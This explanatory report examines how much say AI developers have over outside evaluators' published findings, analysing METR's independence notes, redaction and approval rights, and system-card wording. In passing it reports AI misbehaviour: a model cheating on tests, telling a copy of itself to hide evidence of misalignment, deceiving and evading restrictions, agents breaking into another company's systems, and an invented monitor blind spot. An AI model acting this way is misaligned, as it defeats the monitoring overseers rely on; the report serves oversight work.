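# Disclosing a Developer's Right to Review, Redact or Block an Outside AI Evaluator's Published Statement

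## What say can an AI developer have over an outside evaluator's published statement?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, sometimes let outside organisations test those models or check the developers' safety claims. These external evaluators include nonprofits like METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research, firms like Irregular, and government bodies like the UK AI Security Institute. Part of what an evaluator learns then reaches the public in a statement that policymakers, insurers and ordinary users can treat as an independent check.

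When an outside evaluator's work depends on facts that the developer keeps secret, the two sides first sign a confidentiality agreement, which may let the developer review a draft of the evaluator's statement, remove passages or block publication. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers typically grant this access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

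### From agreement to publication

An engagement begins with a contract that sets what the evaluator may see, how it must store and handle that material, and what it may publish. Facts the developer shares under the contract are non-public information, a category that can also include an unreleased model's answers to the evaluator's own questions.

Next, the developer gives the evaluator access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists what the company has given evaluators: early versions of a model, some internal test results, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning text it writes before it answers. The evaluator then runs its own tests, or reads the developer's methods and results and judges whether they are sound. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025),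 a report on practice among the industry body's member developers, calls the first job robustness and the second confirmation. Members also use outsiders for "supplementation", where an expert designs tests for the developer's internal use, and this work may never lead to a public statement.

The developer usually gets the results before anyone else. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) studies assessments in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and it assumes that evaluators first share their full findings with the developer in private. One good reason for this is that the developer can fix problems quickly. When METR discovered a bug that left some of the AI agents at Anthropic unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

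After the private findings, the evaluator drafts a report and the developer reads it. The developer's review can improve a report as well as weaken it. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had planned to spend two days on site. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI agreed to further visits so that the investigators could clear up questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report, bringing the total to six days.

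An outside evaluator's findings may reach the public in one of three forms. The evaluator may publish its own report, with methods and numbers. It may publish an attestation, a signed public statement about results that readers cannot see in full. Brundage and colleagues suggest a variant for future audits in which the developer publishes a summary, the auditor attests that the summary is fair, and only the board, some executives and in some cases a regulator get the whole report. Or the findings may appear as a passage in the developer's system card, which describes a new model's properties and risks. Brundage and colleagues find that system cards and related publications are the most common outlet today, and many cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently refers to third-party assessment without naming the assessors.

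One engagement can produce more than one published statement. OpenAI publishes summaries of outside tests in its system cards and has also let METR, Apollo Research and Irregular publish longer accounts after a review.

### Why developers ask to read first

The most obvious reason to give a developer a say is to protect trade secrets. An evaluator that works inside a company, or even one that only exchanges technical questions with its engineers, picks up details it did not ask for, and some may end up in a draft by accident. Evaluators accept this concern. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) called it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidental leaks of intellectual property.

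Security is a related worry, since a precise account of how a monitoring system fails also shows readers how to get past it. Legal exposure is another concern. Charnock and colleagues point out that board minutes and incident reports may become open to compelled disclosure once a developer has shared them, and that developers may fear an assessment will turn up improprieties. Brundage and colleagues note that in biosecurity, even the test questions and answer keys may contain information too dangerous to publish widely. OpenAI says its review is for accuracy as well as confidentiality.

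Some of these reasons are better than others. Revealing a training method harms the developer and doesn't help the public understand risk, so readers lose little when it is removed. Removing a passage because it is embarrassing is harder to justify, since it may be just what the reader needed. Developers do have a serious argument for review in both cases, which is that they would show evaluators less if they had no control over what was published. Charnock and colleagues agree, and expect redaction rights to lower the barrier to taking part, but they still want those rights to be narrow.

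A developer's say over an evaluator's statement matters more when readers can't see the results behind it. If the evaluator publishes its test logs and scores, a careful reader can catch a summary that is more favorable than the evidence. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a summary could leave out. METR tries to estimate the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model completes on half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting a task's hidden answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) when it excluded the cheating attempts. METR published all of this and said that none of the figures was a robust measurement. A statement that gave only "about 11 hours" would have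 been true, but a reader without the other results could not have noticed what was missing.

### The powers, from weakest to strongest

The powers below are ordered by how much of the intended text they let a developer keep from the reader, and by whether the reader could tell. Each is compared with editorial control, which is the evaluator's final say over findings, interpretation and wording.

A *courtesy copy* is a draft that the evaluator sends to the developer for notice or comment. The developer can object but cannot require changes, so the evaluator keeps full editorial control.

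*Correction of facts* gives the developer a right to point out errors before publication. Charnock and colleagues propose a time limit for it. Brundage and colleagues would also let the company add context and respond to preliminary conclusions, on condition that the audit record documents its responses. How much power the developer gains depends on who decides what counts as an error. If the evaluator decides, the developer can do little more than read the statement early and comment by a deadline. But a developer that makes the decision itself can treat "your test was unrepresentative" as a factual correction, which in effect gives it a right to approve the statement.

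*Redaction of listed categories* is a contractual power to have stated kinds of information removed. Charnock and colleagues cite a list from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that covers security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive and third-party confidential material but excludes findings that are simply unfavourable. The exclusion is the main protection, because "commercially sensitive" could otherwise describe nearly any bad news. Even with it, somebody has to rule on the doubtful cases, and Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration for these. An evaluator can also limit the damage by telling readers, in a redaction summary statement, whether the removed material was important to its conclusions.

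*Redaction of any non-public information* lets the developer remove a passage by showing only that it was not already public. The passage need not be sensitive or fall into a listed category. OpenAI had this power over the Hugging Face investigation, except for an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. Evaluators seek special access to learn things that are not public, so the power covers most of what makes their work worth reading. The evaluator can still publish the rest.

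An *approval right* lets a developer block a statement by withholding consent. The developer can stop a whole report by doing nothing, whereas redaction requires it to act. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements that show such a right in full. Under one excerpt, an evaluator may use its work for research and academic publication only if the use is non-commercial, the evaluator discloses no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and it submits the work to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and whatever the evaluator created or discovered by using that model.

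Two other excerpts have opposite effects on what an evaluator can say. One makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so an evaluator would need permission even to tell readers about the approval right (OpenAI's own publication of the excerpts eases this for the terms it printed). The other exempts research results that come from a version of the technology available to the general public, so an evaluator can be free to say more once a model launches. It also lets confidentiality lapse after two years, except for trade secrets.

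A *silent exit* is the developer's option to leave an assessment before publication with no public note that it took part. It gives the developer more control than a right of approval because readers have no sign that anything is missing. If a developer refuses consent, people may still know that an evaluation happened and wonder where the report is. If one developer silently exits a study of five, the report on the other four looks complete. Charnock and colleagues discuss a weaker exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings but still makes the engagement's purpose and dates public. They dislike even this clause because it lets a developer keep adverse findings from the public. An approval right may have the same effect as a silent exit if the contract also forbids the evaluator to mention the engagement.

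Two further powers do not fit on this scale, because a developer can hold them together with any of the others or with none.

*Control of timing* covers when the evaluator gets access and when its statement may appear. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators have rarely received access more than a few weeks before launch. A review without a deadline can delay a report until after the launch and the decisions it might have informed. Developers may also choose when to commission an assessment, and Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to do so when they expect good results.

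*Authorship of the text* means that the developer writes the public account of the evaluator's work, as in a system card. The question is then whether the evaluator has any right to review, correct or disown that account. The attestation of fairness that Brundage and colleagues propose would give the evaluator such a right. A developer can also choose to be open about the evaluator's work. When outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI reported which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the rest, though it still chose how to describe the recommendations.

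### One unfavourable finding under each power

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose an evaluator has tested a model that is already on sale and, under a confidentiality agreement, has also tested the monitoring system with which the developer watches that model at work inside the company. The developer has said in public that its monitoring would catch sabotage. The evaluator's draft reads:

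> In 50 runs, the public model tried to switch off a logging tool six times. The developer's internal monitor missed 14 of the 40 such attempts we staged, because it does not read work the model hands to copies of itself. We do not think the developer's claim about its monitoring is justified.

Only the sentence about the 50 runs is based entirely on public access. The verdict depends on the sentence about the monitor, which contains non-public information.

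| Power the developer holds | What a reader would find in public |
|---|---|
| Courtesy copy | The whole passage, perhaps with a reply from the developer elsewhere |
| Correction of facts | The whole passage, with a wrong figure put right if the evaluator agrees that it was wrong |
| Redaction of listed categories | The 50 runs, the 14 misses out of 40 and the verdict; the reason for the misses disappears as security-sensitive |
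| Redaction of any non-public information | The 50 runs, then a gap; the verdict survives only if the contract treats it as the evaluator's opinion |
| Approval | Whatever the developer consents to: the whole passage, a milder one, or nothing about the monitor |
| Silent exit | Nothing, and no sign that anyone tested the monitor |
| Control of timing | The whole passage, possibly months late |
| Authorship of the text | A line in the system card, such as "An external evaluator tested our monitoring and made recommendations, which we are implementing" |

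The middle of the table can mislead a reader most. With only the 50 runs in print, the evaluator appears to have found a model that sometimes misbehaves, and the developer's public claim that its monitoring would catch such behaviour still appears to hold. The partial text is more reassuring than the full one, even though all of it is true and written by the evaluator. A redaction summary statement would help a great deal. One added sentence, saying that the missing passage was important to the evaluator's view of the monitoring, would warn the reader against the reassuring interpretation without revealing the flaw.

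If the developer must approve the evaluator's statement before publication, a reader who sees a mild passage can't tell whether the finding itself was mild or the wording was softened to get approval.

Unfavourable verdicts that draw on non-public material do get published. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development, and it gave METR additional non-public materials to review that argument. In its published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is evidence against the view that such arrangements always suppress unfavourable verdicts, but it is only one case, and outsiders cannot count the verdicts that were never published.

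### Rights, understandings and self-restraint

In statements about developer review, what a contract allows the developer to do is often confused with what the developer intended, what it did, or what the evaluator chose to leave out for its own reasons.

METR disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol's risks that depended on non-public information, although the two had an informal understanding that the review was a check for confidentiality and intellectual-property problems. Such an understanding shows readers how both sides expected the review to go, but the evaluator can't enforce it if a new legal team or a much worse finding changes the developer's mind.

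METR also reported that it had made no changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, so on its account OpenAI had the right but did not use it against the findings. An unused right is more reassuring if the developer had a strong motive to use it. Even if ten mild reports all passed review, readers would still know little about how the developer would treat a damaging one. Nor does a redaction show that a developer suppressed findings, since it may have removed only a server address.

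Hazard redaction removes material because publishing it could help someone cause harm, no matter who asks for the removal. For example, an evaluator with no contract would still leave out the answer key to a test about pathogens. Confidentiality redaction protects the developer's interests, and the evaluator agrees to it because it promised to. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the evaluator would have cut the passage even if the developer had been happy to see it published.

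Some passages are hard to classify. In the invented case, disclosing the monitor's blind spot is hazardous until the developer fixes it, and embarrassing to the developer even afterward. A developer that still wants the sentence removed a year after the fix must be relying on confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues accept information hazards as a legitimate reason to omit things from public documents, but think such reasons don't come close to explaining how little evaluators and developers now publish.

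An evaluator who holds back may leave no trace, whereas an edited conclusion may survive in an earlier draft or an email. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff. In the invented passage, the evaluator might write "the monitoring could be extended" instead of "we do not think the claim is justified" before the developer sees a draft. Nobody would have exercised a redaction right, and a note stating that the developer requested no changes would be true. An approval right probably makes such softening more likely, because the evaluator drafts with the reviewer in mind, but the hope of early access to the next model could also cause it when the developer receives only a courtesy copy.

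## What do reports that needed the developer's approval disclose?

Among evaluators, METR's disclosures about approval are the easiest to follow over time. Since August 2025 it has attached a "Note on independence" to each of the four model reports it has produced with a developer. These reports cover OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The labels in METR's own list of reports are less informative. The list, on the web page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, covers fifteen model evaluations since March 2023. It marks twelve as "Partnership" and the three on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models as "No company involvement". The "Partnership" label shows that the developer took part, but not what say it had over the text. METR uses it both for GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI had to approve the post, and for Claude Opus 5.5, where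 Anthropic could edit a summary that METR then signed off.

### What METR removed from the GPT-5 report

METR published its GPT-5 evaluation on 7 August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two kinds of evidence used in addition to test scores. An automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model and OpenAI's practices, and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

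After OpenAI's review, METR cut material of both kinds. METR's Lucas Sato listed the cuts when a reader asked about the report on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. METR had removed details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato repeated METR's statement that none of this had affected its conclusions or tone. He also thought such a review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. Other readers seem to have found the list useful, since the comment had a score of 34 within about two months, while his other two comments on the site had 2 each.

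Sato's answer deals with whether the cuts changed METR's conclusions, but the cuts could still make those conclusions harder for anyone else to check. METR's next report on an OpenAI model shows why the exact wording of an assurance matters. METR summarised OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, including that OpenAI had put "no direct training pressure" on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. A careful reader would want to know whether "direct" was OpenAI's word or METR's, because indirect pressure might have the same effect. METR said that it had not verified these assurances and was assuming they were true, so part of its conclusion depended on statements from OpenAI that the public had only in paraphrase.

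### A visible gap in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report

Readers of the same report, from November 2025, can see where a confidential fact is missing. METR assessed whether models that OpenAI might build over the following six months could be dangerous. It projected the growth in models' time horizon, its measure of task length, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally for 60 days before release. In the worst case, the time horizon would reach 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered anything below 20 hours too short for the catastrophic risks it was studying.

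METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. OpenAI later shared confidential information, which METR said let it make "a more confident determination", and METR kept the 20-hour bound. In its table of OpenAI's assurances, METR summarised what OpenAI had said in support of four of METR's assumptions. For the fifth, on the 20-hour bound, it wrote only that OpenAI had shared confidential information. Readers can tell that information is missing and which number it supports, but not whether 60 days turned out to be too long or too short.

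The report also discloses that METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version on 14 November and published on 19 November, so OpenAI had at most five days to review it. METR was probably making its own revisions during that time, so even someone with both versions could not easily tell which changes came from OpenAI.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol note, clause by clause

METR's June 2026 note on GPT-5.6 Sol consists of two sentences and a footnote. Nearly all of it repeats the November 2025 note word for word.

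METR writes in the first sentence that it worked under "a standard NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). It paraphrases OpenAI's rights but does not quote the contract. OpenAI has published excerpts from some of its agreements with evaluators, but METR does not mention them or say whether its own agreement contains the same clauses.

In the second sentence, METR names the reviewers as OpenAI's "comms and legal team" and gives the sensitive information OpenAI had shared as the reason for the review. Lawyers are an obvious choice for checking confidentiality, but communications staff are less so, since their job is to look after the company's public image. There may be an innocent explanation, as communications staff tend to handle anything due out around a launch. METR doesn't say which of the reviewers, if any, asked for changes.

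That sentence also makes OpenAI's power look wider than the footnote does. According to the note, OpenAI had to approve the whole post, but according to the footnote, it could not block the parts that depended only on information that had become public. Both can be true if OpenAI read everything but could insist on changes only to some of it. Someone who reads only the note will also miss the informal understanding about the purpose of the review.

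METR doesn't say who at OpenAI shared that understanding or whether anyone wrote it down. This matters because the people who arrange an evaluation may not be the ones who review the report. For example, lawyers reviewing the draft might not know about an understanding METR reached with researchers.

METR says that the review didn't alter its conclusions, takeaways or tone, and that it made no other changes that it "considered problematic". That would be true whether OpenAI had requested no changes or had requested twenty cuts that METR accepted as harmless. METR doesn't say how many changes OpenAI requested, what kind they were, or whether it refused any. A refused request would be worth knowing about because it would show what OpenAI had wanted to keep from the public.

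METR is also the only judge of which changes were problematic. The GPT-5 list gives some idea of its standard, because METR considered the removal of reasoning extracts and checklist wording acceptable. A researcher who wanted to check for herself whether the model had been holding back might disagree. Readers of the note have to trust METR's judgement about what matters as well as its honesty.

METR changed two words in the footnote between November and June. The November version let METR freely publish anything that depended only on *access* that was now public, and the June version replaced *access* with *information*. The new wording more clearly covers facts that OpenAI has published, such as a benchmark score, along with results that anyone could reproduce using the released model, though the change may just be tidying. Under either wording, OpenAI's power over what METR can publish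 shrinks as OpenAI makes more public, so METR could in principle say more about a model a year after launch than on the day. The other change was from "this pilot" in November to "this evaluation" in June.

### Which findings OpenAI could have blocked

OpenAI gave METR much that the public did not have, including the model's raw chain of thought, a version of the model that METR calls "railfree" (apparently one without the usual safeguards), a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex coding software for testing, and updated answers to a questionnaire METR had used for its pilot Frontier Risk Report. OpenAI also shared benchmark scores and incidents from its internal use of the model. METR does not sort its findings by source, so the right-hand column below is an inference from applying the footnote's wording to them.

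| METR's finding on GPT-5.6 Sol | What METR based it on | Could OpenAI have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon estimates from about 11 to more than 270 hours, none of them robust | METR's own test runs | Not once the public could use the same model |
| Software and research abilities not significantly beyond the state of the art, and no fully automated AI research | Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend | Yes, if the scores were not public |
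| A tendency to cheat and to conceal misbehaviour | METR's observations and the incidents OpenAI shared | In part |
| A reassuring sign that OpenAI would catch more dangerous misalignment | The same incidents, OpenAI's internal monitoring, and its practice of not training against the chain of thought | Yes, unless OpenAI had published the facts |

The two reassuring findings, in the second and fourth rows, depend most on what OpenAI supplied. OpenAI could have blocked them but had little reason to, so readers learn little about the review from their publication.

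Some unfavourable material did get through the review. METR reported that the incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. It also reported a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get around restrictions, and warned that if later models misbehaved less, they might only have learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring, which an evaluation before release could not rule out. A communications team intent on a flattering report would probably have objected to all of this. Its publication therefore supports METR's account of the review, but only up to a point, because OpenAI had chosen to share the incidents and knew that METR was going to write about the model.

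### A warning that few readers will meet

METR concludes from OpenAI's legal right that readers should not interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight" or as accountability that the public can rely on METR to provide. This is unusually frank for an evaluator describing its own work, and more useful than a general statement that it values its independence.

The disclosure is also in a footnote. The summary above it begins by calling the work "an independent external evaluation", which fairly describes who ran the tests and reached the conclusions, but a reader could easily take "independent" to cover publication too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* called the work "an independent evaluation by METR" and reported the cheating, the range of estimates and METR's caution about them, but not OpenAI's approval. This omission did no obvious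 harm, since the findings that made the news were unfavourable to OpenAI and came mostly from METR's own test runs. It would matter more in a story reporting that an outside evaluator had found a new model safe.

METR itself has left OpenAI's review and approval out of its shorter accounts. Its progress report for summer 2025 describes the GPT-5 evaluation as a big step forward without mentioning the review. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) covers the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation in a sentence and does not mention the approval. Progress reports have little room for contract terms, and both link to the full evaluation reports. But policymakers and donors, for whom METR wrote the warning, are more likely to read the short version.

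### METR's case for accepting the terms

METR defends the arrangement by arguing that developers should be able to share technical details with an outsider who will not pass them on. It also says that third-party evaluation is still young, and that it wants to try out "the mechanics and content" of such evaluations without "the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship".

METR's own work supports the first ground. METR examined 81 transcripts that showed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming, and found no sign that it had considered doing so. Someone with ordinary access to the model could not have run that check. METR called the evidence weak, but it was better than none, and METR included the result in its published report.

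The second ground, that evaluators accept weak publication rights in order to learn how evaluations should work, depends on those rights improving as evaluators learn. If the rights don't improve, the trial has become the normal arrangement. METR changed its term from "pilot" to "evaluation" between the two notes while OpenAI's rights stayed the same, which looks a little like that.

Later agreements give METR some support. In November 2026, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Apollo Research obtained similar terms from OpenAI that month for an assessment of whether models could covertly work against their developers. According to Apollo's account, quoted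 in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo also accepted a restriction that METR's notes do not mention. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's remark may be the first sign of a problem, and this rule can keep Apollo from reporting it. But if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

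Evaluators' freedom to disclose has not steadily grown. In July and August 2026, within weeks of the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to test its monitoring system. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two groups could not independently disclose the redactions. Those terms might not have allowed a sentence like METR's about unproblematic changes. The groups said they expected more transparency in future.

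Approval rights still exist. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a system with three levels of outside assessment. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, METR is the only evaluator at the highest level, and Anthropic has given up the right to block what METR publishes. Evaluators at the middle level may also publish without Anthropic's approval. At the lowest level, evaluators such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* also reports that the need for authorisation varies by level. In biosecurity, an approval right might help keep dangerous details out of print, but neither article gives that as Anthropic's reason. The questions that METR's footnote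 leaves open about GPT-5.6 Sol also remain open for any SecureBio result that Anthropic has cleared.

### Evaluators' findings in developers' own documents

When an evaluator's findings appear in a developer's system card, readers may not know who wrote them. In the fourth note to its summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation, METR (2026) explains that it worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the text, which Anthropic could then review and edit. METR adds that it signed off the final version, and that the text on its website is taken from Anthropic's system card.

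Under these terms, each side had a kind of veto. METR could refuse to sign, and Anthropic could edit the text and controlled the card in which it appeared. For a reader, this is better than a passage the developer wrote alone, and for some purposes better than the GPT-5.6 Sol terms, because METR had to agree to the wording itself. But readers can't tell from "had the opportunity to review and edit" how much Anthropic changed, if anything. The GPT-5.6 Sol footnote has gaps too, but it at least includes a claim about which changes METR did not make.

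METR examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company's internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI, and adds, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination."

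Anthropic wrote that sentence itself and did not name the testers in it. METR's evaluation covers the same subject, so a reader who knows of both will probably connect them. The sentence can be accurate, since a finding can be consistent with a claim without verifying it. But someone who reads only the executive summary will see neither METR's name nor its statement that it was not checking a threshold. A card can include both text that the evaluator signed and the developer's own interpretation of external testing, with only the interpretation in the part that busy people read.

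The developer's account is sometimes clearer than the evaluator's. When a reader asked which version of GPT-5 METR had tested, Sato replied that it was the "thinking" version and that section 5.1.3.7 of OpenAI's system card, which covers METR's evaluation, was clearer on this point than METR's own post. He didn't say who had written the section. When an evaluator also publishes separately, as METR did here, readers can compare the two accounts, so it matters less who wrote the developer's. Readers can do the same for gpt-oss, because METR released its own summary of its input to OpenAI's risk assessment.

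Developers also quote evaluators in launch announcements, where they have even more reason to be selective. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well models cope with unfamiliar interactive environments. Kamradt calls Astra "the best model we've ever tested". OpenAI prints his name beneath the quote, so readers can tell whose opinion it is, but OpenAI chose to include it.

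ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the scores behind the praise. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a second set-up that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Both results are consistent with Kamradt's sentence, and readers can see on the evaluator's own page how much the achievement depended on the set-up. When a developer refers to outside assessors without naming them, readers don't know whose page to look for.

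## What do reports published without the developer's approval disclose?

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR study without the right to approve the public report on it. METR published that report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on 19 May 2026, about five weeks before the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, which OpenAI did have to approve. METR called the new terms a meaningful improvement on arrangements that had required it to submit some reports for approval.

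Each of the four developers could still remove any non-public information about itself from the Frontier Risk Report. Readers can't assume that METR's other risk reports from 2026 came out on the same terms. METR's list of its work labels both the Frontier Risk Report and a review of Anthropic's own risk report from the same month as "Partnership", but Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

### How four developers shaped a report they could not approve

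METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies between 16 February and 16 March 2026 could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

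METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The public report is over 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a courtesy copy, which it described as a notice, not a request for approval. It made minor edits in response to their comments, for accuracy or to add information.

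The companies therefore approved or rejected individual facts before they saw the public text, which makes it harder to cut a fact because of the argument it supports. This protection is partial, since each company had METR's private report and could guess much of the argument in the public one. Companies could also have METR anonymise a fact instead of removing it. Readers would then learn that one of the four companies had done something, but not which one.

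A company could also withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved its first non-public fact for publication. METR wrote the private reports before asking for these approvals, so a company could apparently read an unfavourable assessment of itself and then withdraw.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company left. If one with poor monitoring did, the remaining four make developers in general look better than they are.

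METR can't easily announce that no developer withdrew from a study. If it did so after one study but not the next, readers would conclude that a developer had withdrawn from the second, and the withdrawal would no longer be silent. Allowing silent withdrawal is also slightly unfair to developers METR never approached, because outsiders can't tell them apart from one that withdrew.

METR offered the silent exit partly to keep good working relationships with the companies. It says openly that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments to follow clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see.

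### Why some removals left no trace

The Frontier Risk Report begins with a redaction summary statement in which METR says that, apart from the removals it explicitly notes, none of the four companies took out anything important to its conclusions.

Suppose a company removes ten passages and METR thinks two of them were important. METR describes those two in the text. It can leave the other eight removals unmarked, and the summary statement is still true. The statement would also be true if the company had removed eighty unimportant passages, so readers can't learn from it how much is missing.

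METR confirms in a note that the companies removed several "interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims, and that it did not mark these removals. It marked a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls this judgment subjective. "Highly relevant" sounds like a higher bar than "important", the word in the summary statement, so someone who reads only the statement may expect METR to have marked more removals than it did.

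In this case the unmarked removals probably made METR's claims look weaker, since the missing details supported them. METR doesn't say which claims lost material, so a reader can't tell whether a claim that looks poorly supported had better support that a company removed.

Some facts missing from one report appear in a later one. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring, and METR published an account that month. METR first discussed some of the findings in the Frontier Risk Report, nearly two months later. One ordinary reason for such a delay is to give the developer time to fix a weakness.

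### Reviews that Anthropic could have vetoed

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low, and METR reviews some of them. Anthropic can withhold parts of both its own report and METR's review. For its first review, in October 2025, METR received Anthropic's draft both with and without redactions, so it could see what the public would not. Exchanges between Anthropic and METR led to several revisions of both documents.

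In its May 2026 review, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research and development. METR agreed with Anthropic that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence to go on. Quoting either judgment alone could therefore mislead readers. Other evidence persuaded METR, including its own evaluations and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating any key scientific field.

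Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a researcher who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had followed up only with the five people whose first answers implied more risk, which might have nudged them to lower their answers. METR said it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the follow-ups.

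Some of this criticism relied on material that Anthropic had shared privately, including the list of survey questions. Anthropic could have removed this material but did not.

METR's appendix on its process gives the dates of its exchanges with Anthropic. Anthropic shared a non-public supplement with a small METR team on 6 March, and the team could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a joint Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April, then published on 8 May. Anthropic knew METR's objections more than six weeks before the public did, whereas OpenAI had at most five days with METR's preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

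According to the appendix, Anthropic reviewed the text before publication under the confidentiality agreement, mainly to redact sensitive information. METR was allowed to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and it had not. But Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR said this was because the review process was still a pilot, and that it aimed to limit Anthropic's review to redactions in future.

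The published review is better evidence of Anthropic's good faith than it first appears, because Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, from start to finish, that the review was under way. This made the veto harder to use, because a missing review would have been noticeable.

### Two versions of one review

METR published the May review in two versions. The original assesses Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated version accounts for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make in response. In March, METR (2026) had also published two versions of its review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, one for the report of 11 February and one for a revised document it received on 3 March.

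The two May versions differ by two criticisms. Anthropic had written that none of the survey's participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five people Anthropic had followed up with never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted that missing answer as a "no", and METR classed this as a significant issue. The other criticism, a minor one, was that Anthropic had specified "modest" improvements to the surrounding software in its question to staff but left out the word in its risk report, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

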